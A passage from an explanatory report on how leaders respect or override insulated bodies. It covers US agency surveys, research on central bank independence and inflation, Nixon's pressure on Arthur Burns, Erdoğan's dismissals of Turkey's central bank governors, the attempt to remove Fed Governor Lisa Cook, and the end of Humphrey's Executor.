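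The 2020 survey also asked how much an agency's agenda had changed after the 2016 election. The major commissions reported nearly as much change as executive agencies. The Federal Communications Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against job discrimination, reported more change than the Department of Defense or the FDA. Some executive agencies with little legal protection, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported very little. Devins and Lewis conclude that change depends mainly on whether the parties disagree about an agency's work.

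Smaller independent agencies also changed little, but Devins and Lewis attribute much of this to neglect. Presidents have about 1,100 Senate-confirmed posts to fill and are slow to fill the obscure ones. A president who has forgotten an agency is not deferring to it, and he could redirect it if someone brought it to his attention.

*Trump v. Slaughter* weakened the protections on Selin's first scale, and the February 2025 order on independent commissions weakened those on the second by requiring White House review of the commissions' rules. If Selin is right, the order may have done more than the ruling to increase presidents' everyday influence. The ruling also reinforces the order, because a president can now probably dismiss a commissioner who refuses to submit a rule for review.

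### Skill and political leanings

An agency's own staff are unlikely to call themselves unskilled, so the surveys also ask officials about other agencies they work with. Richardson, Clinton and Lewis (2018), in *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill*, used the 2014 answers to rate 159 agencies on skill and 165 on political leaning. Their model gives more weight to officials who have worked with an agency and adjusts for some officials judging more harshly than others.

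The Federal Reserve, the president's Council of Economic Advisers and the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, rated among the most skilled. The Bureau of Indian Affairs and the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, rated among the least. Officials saw defense, intelligence and law enforcement agencies as the most conservative, and agencies for social welfare, foreign aid and civil rights as the most liberal. The ratings of skill and ideology were hardly related, so in the deference inequality, an agency's advantage in knowledge is a poor guide to how far its aims lie from a given president's.

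Legally independent agencies were not rated as more skilled either. In 2014 the average independent agency was rated lower on skill than the average executive agency (−0.45 against −0.02, on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.2). Small agencies accounted for the gap, since the major commissions averaged 0.13. In 2020 the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, partly because several of the lowest-rated independent agencies had dropped out of the data.

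This comparison doesn't test Gailmard and Patty's argument that secure jobs encourage officials to become experts. The legal protections of a commission mostly cover the few people at the top, and civil-service rules protect career staff in both kinds of agency.

All these ratings come from the 24 percent of invitees who chose to respond in 2014 and the 11 percent who did in 2020. They measure what well-placed insiders believe about an agency, which is close to Carpenter's idea of reputation but may differ from what a president or the public believes.

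### Career officials after a change of president

In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis used personnel records to follow the careers of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They found that senior career officials were more likely to leave after a presidential election, particularly if their agency's views differed from the new president's. This fits Gailmard and Patty's prediction that officials who care about policy will leave when they lose influence over it.

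In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees joined and left government with their party's presidents, but the civil service as a whole showed no such cycle. The two findings are compatible because senior officials are a small part of the workforce and have the most influence to lose. At any time, a sizable share of civil servants worked for a president of the other party.

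Spenkuch and colleagues also examined whether this mismatch affects the performance of officials who manage government contracts. They compared the same official's work under presidents of different parties, so that the results wouldn't reflect one party's supporters being better at the job. When an official and the president belonged to different parties, cost overruns were 8 percent above average. The evidence suggested that these officials were less motivated.

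An effect of this size would hardly stop a president from carrying out a policy. It might even encourage a president to replace career staff, since presidents have less reason to keep officials who perform worse under a leader they oppose.

Both studies describe periods when presidents mostly left the career service alone. Between September 2024 and January 2026, the federal workforce shrank by 12 percent, the largest reduction since the 1990s, according to *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service. The group also reported in March 2026 that the government had its largest political workforce in at least 40 years and its smallest senior career leadership in at least 25. The earlier departure rates are therefore a poor guide to how fast a determined president can change an agency's staff. In the group's 2025 survey of federal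 employees, only 22.5 percent were confident that they could report a suspected violation of the law without retaliation.

### Whether a good reputation deters leaders

Carpenter's theory requires that reputation itself make leaders hold back, not just that it correlate with autonomy. None of the surveys, indices and personnel studies above tests this causal claim directly.

The closest result from the citizen surveys is that people who think well of an agency also favor giving it more autonomy, money and power. Since the same people answered both sets of questions, this may show only that they like the agency. Citizens also do not decide whether to overrule it. Much of the wider research examines how reputation affects agencies rather than leaders. *Reputation and bureaucratic politics* (Rimkutė, 2022) reviews many studies of how agencies change their public statements and decisions to protect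 their reputations, and calls for more work on causes and mechanisms.

The layoffs of 2025 offer an indirect test, because a president's cost-cutting team chose among many agencies within a few months. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, examined which of 123 agencies had layoffs by May 12. The layoffs would have influenced any survey taken afterward, so Wu had language models released before the layoffs compare every pair of agencies. One model's ratings of political leaning closely matched officials' 2014 ratings (correlation 0.90).

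Agencies that the models rated as more liberal were more likely to have layoffs, after allowing for budget and staff size. Layoffs were also more likely at agencies that a model rated as "knowledge institutions", meaning those that produce or spread knowledge or support universities and the press. This held among agencies with similar political leanings. The National Institutes of Health, which federal executives had rated among the most skilled agencies in 2014, was rated near the top as a knowledge institution.

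Expertise did not guarantee protection in 2025, and for some agencies being known for it may have been a liability. But producing knowledge is different from having a reputation for doing it well, and no earlier expert survey exists to check the models' ratings on this point. Wu also records only whether an agency had layoffs, and makes no claim about what caused them. A better test would add the officials' skill ratings, which Wu's analysis leaves out. Because skill and political leaning are hardly related, this should show whether skilled agencies fared better than less skilled ones with similar politics.

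Even a clear correlation between reputation and independence could have other explanations. Independence may produce the good reputation, since an agency that leaders leave alone can keep experienced staff and do better work. An uncontroversial task may also produce both. For example, the political parties seldom disagree about the National Transportation Safety Board's accident investigations, and new presidents change its agenda little. The board would probably have some independence even if its reputation were only average.

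To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow agencies through events that changed their reputations but not their staff, their tasks or how closely their aims matched the leader's, and check whether leaders then overruled them more or less often. They could instead run an experiment, giving legislators or their aides different accounts of an agency's reputation and asking whether they would override the same decision. But a politician risks nothing by overruling an agency in a questionnaire, which limits the experiment.

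## Statistical evidence on central bank independence

Central banks offer a better statistical test of legal protection than the American agencies in the surveys do. Nearly every country has one, many have rewritten the law that governs it, and inflation is a rough measure of the results that can be compared across countries. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (2020) counts 266 changes to central banks' legal independence between 1985 and 2012, 236 of them in developing countries.

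A central bank sets short-term interest rates. Lower rates make borrowing cheaper, which can raise output and employment for a time but also tends to raise prices. Politicians of all parties tend to want lower rates than their central bankers do, so the two regularly disagree.

### Why governments tie their own hands

In the deference inequality, a leader accepts an agency's decision because the agency knows more or has allies who can cause trouble. The economic case for an independent central bank holds even if the bank knows no more than the government. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) traces this case to a 1983 model by Robert Barro and David Gordon, in which the problem is the government's own temptation to inflate.

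Inflation raises output mainly when it comes as a surprise. Workers who agreed to a wage when they expected stable prices become cheaper to employ once prices rise, so firms hire more of them. In a simple version of the model, the government's loss is

inflation² + B × (surprise inflation − K)²

Surprise inflation is actual inflation minus what people expected. K is the surprise that would raise output as much as the government wants, and B is how much the government cares about output compared with stable prices. Suppose K is 4 percentage points and B is 0.5.

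If people expect no inflation and the government delivers none, its loss is 8. It can reduce that loss to about 5.3 by creating inflation of 1.33 percent. But people can work this out, so they will not expect zero. When they expect inflation of e, the government's best choice is B × (e + K) / (1 + B). Their expectations are correct only when this equals e, which happens at B × K, or 2 percent. Because people expect that inflation, it doesn't raise output, and the loss is 12. The government would be better off at zero, but it can't credibly promise zero, because it would break the promise as soon as people believed it.

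In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If the banker's B is 0.25, people expect 1 percent inflation and get it. The government's loss, measured with its own B of 0.5, falls from 12 to 9. In this simple version, a banker with a B of zero would reduce the loss further but would also ignore recessions, and Rogoff did not recommend going that far.

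The arrangement works only if the government can't overrule the banker. If it can, people will expect 2 percent again, whoever runs the bank. That is why central bankers get long terms and limits on dismissal, although a legislature that passes such a law can also repeal it. The economist Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that if a government cannot commit itself to low inflation, the government and its central bank together cannot either. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) begins with a children's story that makes a similar point. Frog puts a box of cookies on a high shelf so that he and Toad will stop eating them, and Toad points out that they can climb a ladder.

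Politicians may also have a selfish reason to respect central bank independence. In a model by Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), a central banker who strongly dislikes inflation improves the incumbent's chance of re-election, so governments choose bankers who are tougher on inflation than is best for society. Evidence from developed countries and from the introduction of the euro fits the model. If this is why leaders respect central banks, the motive gives little protection against a leader who does not care about the next election.

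### How researchers score independence

Cukierman and colleagues read the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 and scored 16 features from 0 to 1. A law scores 0.83 on dismissal if the governor can be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if the executive can dismiss the governor unconditionally. The overall score is a weighted average. Rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal count for 20 percent, the bank's authority over policy for 15 percent, and its legal objectives for 15 percent. Limits on lending to the government count for the other 50 percent, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money.

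Garriga (2016) extended this work in *Central Bank Independence in the World*, which covers 182 countries from 1970 to 2012 and records reforms that reduced independence as well as those that increased it. Romelli's extended index, in *Trends in central bank independence* (2024), covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and shows a continuing trend toward more independence in both rich and poor countries.

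These scores measure more than freedom from politicians. A law that makes stable prices the bank's main goal raises the score, even though it gives the bank less choice. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, pointed out that Russia's central bank in the early 1990s was independent of the executive but had no duty to keep prices stable, and that counting it as independent would destroy the correlation between independence and low inflation. High scores may therefore be linked to low inflation partly because banks that are told to fight inflation do so.

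A law may also differ from practice, so Cukierman and colleagues counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. They suggest that independence declines seriously when turnover exceeds a threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year. Most governments serve for at least four years, so above that rate governors start to leave sooner than the politicians who appoint them. Argentine law gave governors four-year terms, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. From 1950 to 1989 they lasted about 13 months on average.

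The figures below are for the 1980s, with inflation converted from the logarithms that Cukierman and colleagues report.

| Country | Legal score | Changes of governor per year | Average annual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.10 | 5% |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.40 | 51% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.00 | about 320% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.30 | 3% |

Turkey's law protected its central bank's independence almost as much as US law did. Japan had low inflation with one of the weakest such laws among rich countries. Across all the countries studied, the correlation between scores for legal independence and how often central bank governors were replaced was practically zero.

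Turnover is an imperfect measure too, because a governor who always obeys may keep the job for decades. Cukierman and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the lowest turnover rates, including those of Iceland and the United Kingdom. Perfect obedience and perfect autonomy look the same in the data, a problem that Caughey and colleagues describe.

### Independence and inflation

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known result in this field. They combined two earlier indices into a four-point scale and found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Using their more detailed score, Cukierman and colleagues found the same in 21 industrial countries but not in 51 developing countries. In developing countries, inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often, regardless of the bank's legal independence.

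A correlation like this can arise even if independence does not lower inflation. A public that hates inflation might demand both stable prices and an independent bank. In the turnover result, high inflation might be the cause, since it gives a government a reason to replace the governor.

Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, compared inflation in 62 countries from 1973 to 1994. Among 18 rich countries, a score for legal central bank independence that was 0.5 higher went with inflation about 3.7 percentage points lower. With controls for eight other characteristics, including imports, government debt, political instability and earlier inflation, the difference shrank to about 1.7 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. In the other countries, greater legal independence went with higher inflation.

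Campillo and Miron conclude that institutional arrangements hardly matter, which is probably too strong for the rich countries. Eighteen cases are very few for separating the effects of nine variables. Controlling for inflation between 1948 and 1972 may also hide part of the effect of independence, because a bank that had been independent since the 1950s would have lowered inflation in both periods.

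More data have not settled the question. Garriga finds that the association between independence and inflation depends heavily on which countries a study includes. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli find in *Long run inflation* (2025) that greater legal independence lowers inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. Contrary to most earlier work, they also find that the long-run effect is larger in developing countries. If they are right, studies that measure effects over only a few years will miss most of the benefit.

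Research on 37 advanced economies, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025), found, however, that central banks performed better where a country's institutions were better overall, and that their independence had no significant effect. The comparison covers the decades of generally low inflation before 2022, when most rich countries had independent central banks, so there may have been too little variation to detect an effect. But the result is also consistent with central bank laws working well mainly in countries where governments generally obey the law.

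### Posen's coalition argument

Adam Posen, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, offered a different explanation. He argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that a central bank can keep inflation low only if a powerful group defends it when its policies hurt. Raising interest rates to reduce inflation puts people out of work, and they have a reason to demand that politicians step in. Posen argued that the financial industry is best placed to resist this demand, and that its support explains why some countries made their central banks legally independent.

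Banks have a reason to dislike inflation. Posen cites research that found unexpected inflation lowered American banks' share prices more than those of most other companies between 1962 and 1985. Banks also talk to central bankers constantly, hire them when they retire and help supply candidates for governor.

To test the argument, Posen built an index of how effectively a country's financial industry could oppose inflation. A country gained a point if its banks could combine at least two of lending, securities and insurance, because the industry would then share more interests. It gained as much as one point if someone other than the central bank supervised banks, since a supervisor makes enemies among the firms it regulates. It gained another point if it had a federal constitution, which Posen thought gave nationally organized groups more influence over national questions. He then subtracted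 the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belonged to different parties, because a fragmented legislature gives local interests more chances to bargain.

In 17 rich countries from the 1950s to the 1980s, those scoring one standard deviation higher on this index tended to have legal independence scores 0.10 higher and annual inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. When Posen controlled for the index, the legal score no longer predicted inflation. The results were similar but weaker when he added 15 developing countries.

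Posen's account fits Carpenter's second condition for autonomy, but here the coalition creates legal independence as well as defending it. Posen's coalition is also much narrower than Carpenter's. Pinchot had the support of women's clubs and ranchers, while Posen's central bank depends mainly on one industry. That dependence puts the bank at greater risk of capture.

Several things weaken Posen's case. His index records laws and constitutions, not lobbying, so it doesn't show that bankers defended anyone. Posen is right that central bank independence could hardly have caused federalism, but something else could have caused both. He himself describes how the American occupiers of West Germany encouraged a decentralized state and how its new central bank followed the same federal plan. Belgium also fits his argument poorly, because in the 1980s it had the highest value on his index yet one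 of the lowest legal independence scores among rich countries.

According to the index, Brazil should also have had strong opposition to inflation, but it suffered repeated hyperinflation. Posen explains that Brazilian banks had learned to profit from rapidly rising prices and so had no reason to stop them. This is plausible, and bank profits did fall when Brazil introduced a more stable currency. But Posen left Brazil and Argentina, the countries that would have challenged his index most, out of his statistical tests.

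Using Posen's data, Campillo and Miron found that the financial industry's opposition to inflation explained little of the difference in inflation between countries. This is evidence against finance as the main cause of low inflation, but central banks may still need some defender, such as savers, pensioners, foreign lenders or voters who remember a hyperinflation. Posen allows for such groups, though he considers the financial industry better organized than any of them. The claim that central banks need some defender is more believable than the claim that they need the financial industry, but it is harder to test because one can nearly always find, after the fact, some group that defended a successful central bank.

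### Political pressure across countries

Another approach is to measure political pressure directly. *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder, 2021) uses regular country reports by two business information firms to record when governments pressed any of 118 central banks between 2010 and 2018, and whether the bank resisted or gave in. In an average year, about 10 percent of the banks were under pressure, nearly always to loosen policy.

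According to *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder's own summary of the research for Econbrowser, political pressure was uncorrelated with legal independence overall, although in poorer countries banks with stronger legal protection faced slightly less pressure. Inflation was higher where banks came under pressure, while legal independence made no clear difference to inflation.

These figures probably understate political influence. A government doesn't need to press a governor who already agrees with it, so the most obedient central banks may never appear in the reports. A bank with strong legal protection might even attract more visible pressure, because its government cannot give it orders. The lack of correlation between legal protection and pressure is therefore weaker evidence against legal protection than it first seems. Causation between pressure and inflation could also run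 in either direction, since politicians may complain when a bank raises rates to fight inflation.

### Nixon and Burns

The best-documented case of pressure comes from the United States. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) searched presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 contacts with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. A president may contact the Fed just to get advice in a recession, so Drechsel looked for a period when the motive was clearly political.

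Nixon believed that he had lost the 1960 election because of tight money. In 1970 he made Arthur Burns, a friend and White House adviser, chairman of the Federal Reserve. At the swearing-in he joked that he respected Burns's independence but hoped Burns would independently decide that Nixon was right. He and Burns were in contact 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971, as Nixon prepared to run again.

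Nixon's secret recordings and Burns's private diary show that the president pressed Burns to stimulate the economy before the 1972 election. Burns wrote in March 1971 that Nixon would "do anything to be reelected". That autumn he recorded a stern letter from the president urging him to expand the money supply, and that November he assured Nixon that he was "looking after that properly". In February 1972 Nixon told him, "I really don't care what you do in April," since only earlier action could affect the economy by the November election.

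In his diary, Burns never quite admits that he changed policy to please Nixon. The economist Robert Hetzel argues that Burns sincerely blamed inflation on causes such as union power rather than monetary policy. But policy in the last quarter of 1971 was looser than economic conditions explained, by more than 1.5 percentage points on one widely used estimate. Burns's colleagues on the committee that sets interest rates cast 22 dissenting votes between his appointment and the 1972 election, 20 of them for tighter policy. After the election, most dissenters wanted easier policy.

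Nixon chose a friend, Arthur Burns, to chair the Federal Reserve and then kept calling him. The evidence suggests that Burns gave way despite having legal protection and colleagues who openly disagreed with the president's preferred policy, so Nixon did not need to dismiss anyone or change a law.

Drechsel uses this episode to estimate how pressure affects the economy. He uses a statistical model to look for moments when contacts with the president increased, interest rates fell and prices rose, and he assumes that such pressure was the main reason for the jump in contacts in late 1971. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 percent over the following decade without improving output or unemployment. In the Barro–Gordon model, prices rise without a gain in output when people see the pressure and expect it to cause inflation.

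The model assumes that prices rise at first, but not that they keep rising for years, so only the continued rise is a finding. Handlan (2024), commenting on an earlier version in *Discussion*, pointed out that the 1970s also had many other shocks. To see whether other events of 1971 could explain the result, Drechsel ran the analysis without the data on contacts and found only a short-lived rise in prices. He also added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s and got similar estimates. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly secure, but the 7 percent figure depends heavily on two presidents and one inflationary period.

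Presidents now have more public ways to apply pressure. Donald Trump had only nine recorded contacts with the Federal Reserve's chair in his first term, but he often attacked the bank on Twitter. *Estimating the effects of political pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2024) cites a study by Francesco Bianchi and colleagues, which compared market prices just before and after his critical tweets and found that the pressure changed market expectations. This shows that investors thought the criticism might work, but it doesn't show that the Federal Reserve obeyed. Such expectations can do harm even if the bank doesn't give in. Bolhuis and colleagues describe a model by Svec and Tortorice in which households suspect political control whenever interest rates match the government's demands too closely. A bank that cuts rates for good reasons could then lose credibility because the president had asked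 for the same cut.

### Appointments as a way around the law

Nixon's choice of Burns illustrates a wider problem. Politicians usually choose the governor, even when the central bank is well protected. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) examined 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They used biographies, international press coverage and a survey answered by 262 economists to judge how independent each new governor was from the government.

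Legal independence rose greatly over this period, but governors did not become more independent. Appointments became more political where a reform protected governors from interference and the bank also gained control over monetary policy. Ioannidou and colleagues suggest that a government that can no longer give the bank orders has more reason to put a loyal person in charge. Governors whom experts saw as more independent when appointed also behaved more independently in office.

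Bolhuis and colleagues found something similar in 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. Using news reports from the time, they classed 38 percent as politically motivated. The share was 48 percent in emerging markets and 13 percent in advanced economies, and was almost unrelated to countries' legal scores. Governors who left in political changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others.

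In the IMF data, interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a while after a political change of governor was announced. Drechsel found no such growth in the United States. Both results may be right, since nine in ten of the IMF cases were in emerging markets, and a new governor may change policy more than a presidential phone call does. But it is still unclear whether leaders gain anything from interfering. If they do get a short boom before an election, fear of the economic consequences will deter them less than Drechsel's estimates imply.

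The new governor's own views also mattered. Long-term inflation expectations rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point within two years when a political appointee favored unconventional policies such as financing the government, but did not change when the appointee was conventional. A leader who appoints a loyal but orthodox economist may therefore face few consequences at first.

Investors react to these appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues found that choosing an appointee who was one standard deviation more independent raised the returns on government bonds by 0.12 percent over the 11 days around the announcement. Investors can respond unusually fast because they don't need to organize first, whereas Wiley spent twenty years assembling his coalition. A government that borrows heavily has to care about how investors react, but an effect of this size would hardly stop a determined leader.

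Legal protection may help explain why political changes of governor are much rarer in advanced economies, but these countries also tend to have strong courts, experienced voters and large bond markets, and nobody has isolated the law's effect. Countries without such support have often had frequent dismissals, loyal appointees and high inflation despite a good central bank law. The most direct evidence that outside support makes a difference comes from governments that were joining the European Union or borrowing under an International Monetary Fund program. They were less inclined to offset reforms with political appointments while an outside body could withhold membership or loans.

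## Cases in which leaders tried to take control of insulated bodies

After a banking crisis in 2001, Turkey rewrote its central bank law so that the bank could set interest rates without government instructions, under a governor with a fixed five-year term. This made the bank an insulated body, meaning one whose leaders or decisions the law shields from day-to-day political control. That legal protection lasted until July 2018, when Turkey adopted a presidential system and a decree removed the five-year term from the law and let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan choose the governor himself. Unlike nearly all economists, Erdoğan believed that high interest rates cause inflation.

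### Turkey's central bank

On July 6, 2019, Erdoğan dismissed the central bank governor, Murat Çetinkaya, by decree and said openly that Çetinkaya had not cut interest rates when told to. The bank's main rate was then 24 percent. Less than three weeks later, at its first meeting under a new governor, Murat Uysal, the bank cut the rate to 19.75 percent. It soon removed its chief economist too. By May 2020 the rate was 8.25 percent.

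The damage took a while to appear. Inflation fell for some months in 2019, because the lira had steadied after a crash the year before. In 2020 the lira lost about 30 percent against the dollar, and in November Erdoğan replaced Uysal with Naci Ağbal, a former finance minister. Ağbal raised the rate from 10.25 percent to 19 percent in four months, and the lira recovered. On March 20, 2021, two days after the last increase, Erdoğan dismissed him too. When markets opened on Monday, the lira at one point fell by about 15 percent.

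Şahap Kavcıoğlu, the Turkish central bank's fourth governor in less than two years, began cutting interest rates in September 2021. In October, President Erdoğan dismissed three members of the committee that sets them. The lira lost about 44 percent of its value in 2021, and official annual inflation reached 85.5 percent in October 2022. Energy prices were also pushing up inflation in other countries that year, but it peaked at about 9 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the euro area.

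Some governors refused to cut rates, investors sold the lira, and TÜSİAD, the association of Turkey's largest companies, publicly asked for a return to orthodox economics. None of them could block a decree. Investors had some influence, since the falling lira probably explains why Erdoğan appointed Ağbal, but that influence lasted only four months. The lasting change came after Erdoğan won re-election in May 2023. He appointed an orthodox finance minister and another new governor, and by March 2024 the bank had raised its rate from 8.5 to 50 percent. Inflation was still above 30 percent in late 2025.

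### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

The Federal Reserve has stronger protection. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause. Congress does not control its budget. A committee with twelve voting members sets interest rates, and five of those members are presidents of regional reserve banks that commercial banks own.

On August 20, 2025, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, William Pulte, publicly accused Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. President Trump demanded her resignation, and five days after the accusation he declared her dismissed. No president had tried to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor before. *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Cook was accused of declaring two properties as her primary residence in 2021,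 before she joined the board, which can bring a lower interest rate. Her lawyers called this an inadvertent error and noted that she had described one of the properties as a vacation home in other documents. Prosecutors have not charged her.

Cook sued three days after the dismissal. On September 9 a district judge ordered the Federal Reserve to keep her in office while the case continued, and on September 15 an appeals court refused to suspend that order. The Supreme Court left the order in place for nine months while it considered the government's request. Cook therefore kept her vote, although the president had publicly declared her fired.

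Investors reacted only mildly to the announcement of her dismissal, perhaps because they expected the courts to stop it. If so, the law reduced the market pressure that might otherwise have discouraged the president.

### What the Supreme Court decided about Cook

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the district judge's order so that Trump's dismissal of Cook could take effect during the lawsuit. The Court refused by five votes to four on June 29, 2026, without deciding whether Trump may dismiss Cook. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority, joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three liberal justices.

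The majority rested its decision on procedure. When Congress wrote the Federal Reserve's law, courts already understood that officials who had fixed terms and could be removed only for cause had a right to notice and a hearing. Cook had received neither. She is entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, but not to anything like a trial. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that an exchange of written documents might be enough.

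Roberts also settled questions that will matter in any second attempt. Courts can review a president's claim of cause and keep the governor in office while they do so. The government had argued that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness counts as cause, while Cook had argued for a short list of serious failings. Roberts rejected both definitions and set a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Without it, he reasoned, a president could use any past misstep as a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted.

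Finally, the majority ruled that the governors' protection is constitutional, although the government had not disputed that. Roberts wrote that the Court would not leave doubt about one of the world's most important financial institutions.

The four dissenters gave different reasons. Clarence Thomas thought the law required only some cause, which the alleged fraud supplied. Samuel Alito, joined by Neil Gorsuch, objected that the Court had answered difficult questions so early in the case that the record did not even contain the mortgage applications. Amy Coney Barrett agreed with Alito on this point, and also called the majority's reading of the district judge's order implausible. The judge had held that conduct before taking office cannot be cause, and had forbidden Cook's removal on the grounds in Trump's letter. The majority left the order in place but read it as blocking only the dismissal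 by that particular letter, so Trump could try again. If he dismisses Cook a second time over the same mortgages, the two sides will probably argue about what the order still forbids.

### The White House inquiry

After the ruling, Trump promised "appropriate action immediately", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. In August, the White House renewed its effort to dismiss Cook. On October 9, Trump set up a committee of inquiry to question her and recommend whether there was cause for dismissal. He ordered her to attend a closed hearing at the White House on November 5, with a transcript to follow.

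The committee's three members all owe their positions to Trump: Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, who leads the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" but at first did not rule out her appearing. They said she would be at official meetings in Europe on the chosen date and could not attend before the Federal Reserve's December meeting.

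On November 17 Cook declined altogether to take part in the White House hearing. Her lawyer wrote that she had no legal duty to participate in an unfair hearing and that doing so would harm the institution, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The committee had already warned that it might hold her absence against her. The hearing is now due on December 14, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14* (2026), and Cook was still a governor in early December.

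Her refusal to attend is risky because the Court required very little process, and a judge might decide that the offer of a hearing was enough. But a panel of the president's own subordinates could support her claim that the outcome was decided in advance. Even if a judge finds the hearing adequate, the government still has to show that the mortgages meet the substantial threshold.

### Powell, Warsh and interest rates

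The administration also pressured Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair. Early in 2026 the Justice Department tried to investigate his testimony to Congress about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas, and the department later dropped the case, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*.

Chairs normally leave the board when their term as chair ends, which gives the president a seat to fill. On April 29 Powell announced that he would stay on as a governor for an unspecified time, the first former chair to do so since 1948. He cited the legal attacks on the institution as his reason, according to AP (2026). His term as a governor runs until January 2028 (Axios, *Powell to remain as Fed governor, denying Trump a key vacancy*, 2026). Trump's appointees held three of the seven seats, so replacing either Powell or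 Cook would have given them a majority. That majority could not set interest rates alone, but the board also approves the choice of regional bank presidents, who hold the other votes on rates.

In May Kevin Warsh became chair. Trump, who wanted lower rates, had appointed him. At Powell's last meeting as chair, four of the twelve committee members had dissented. Stephen Miran wanted a cut, while the other three objected to wording that hinted at future cuts (Federal Reserve, 2026). At Warsh's first meeting, on June 17, the committee voted 12–0 to keep the rate between 3.5 and 3.75 percent. Warsh said at his first press conference that the committee was unanimous about delivering price stability (*Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026).

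The unanimity ended in July, when three regional bank presidents voted for an increase, according to the Federal Reserve. In September the committee raised the rate by a quarter of a point, the first increase in three years. Trump and some of his advisers blamed the wider committee for forcing the increase on Warsh, but Warsh did not act as if he had been outvoted. CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) reports that he spoke of possible further increases so firmly that stocks fell.

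On October 28, six days before the midterm elections, the committee left the rate at 3.75 to 4 percent. Cook and Beth Hammack, a regional bank president, voted for another increase, Gioino (2026) reported in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*. Trump, who was trying to dismiss Cook and had set up a panel to investigate her a few weeks earlier, wanted the opposite. Warsh also reduced the number of meetings at which the committee decides on rates and devoted the others to strategy, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026).

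Trump has pressed for lower rates for more than a year and appointed a new chair, Warsh, yet rates have risen. The Federal Reserve has fared much better than it did when Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, but conditions also helped it. Inflation had been above the 2 percent target for more than five years, and a war in the Middle East was raising energy prices, so even someone who wanted to please the president would have found a cut hard to defend. A period of weak growth and moderate inflation would test Warsh's independence more, because a cut would look reasonable.

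### The Federal Trade Commission and the end of Humphrey's Executor

When Trump took office in January 2025, three of the five members of the Federal Trade Commission were Democrats. He named a new chair at once, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, leaving two members from each party. In March he dismissed the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump alleged none of these. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

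The district court ordered Slaughter's return, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case, so she was out of office long before the final ruling. The Court had already let Trump dismiss members of the National Labor Relations Board, the Merit Systems Protection Board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission in the same way, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Justice Elena Kagan protested in the Supreme Court's 2025 stay order that her colleagues were giving the president control of these agencies one order at a time, before they had overruled the precedent that protected them.

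In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously held that President Franklin Roosevelt could not dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy disagreements. It reasoned that the commission did not exercise executive power, because its work resembled that of a legislature or a court. The Court overruled that decision on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the same commission.

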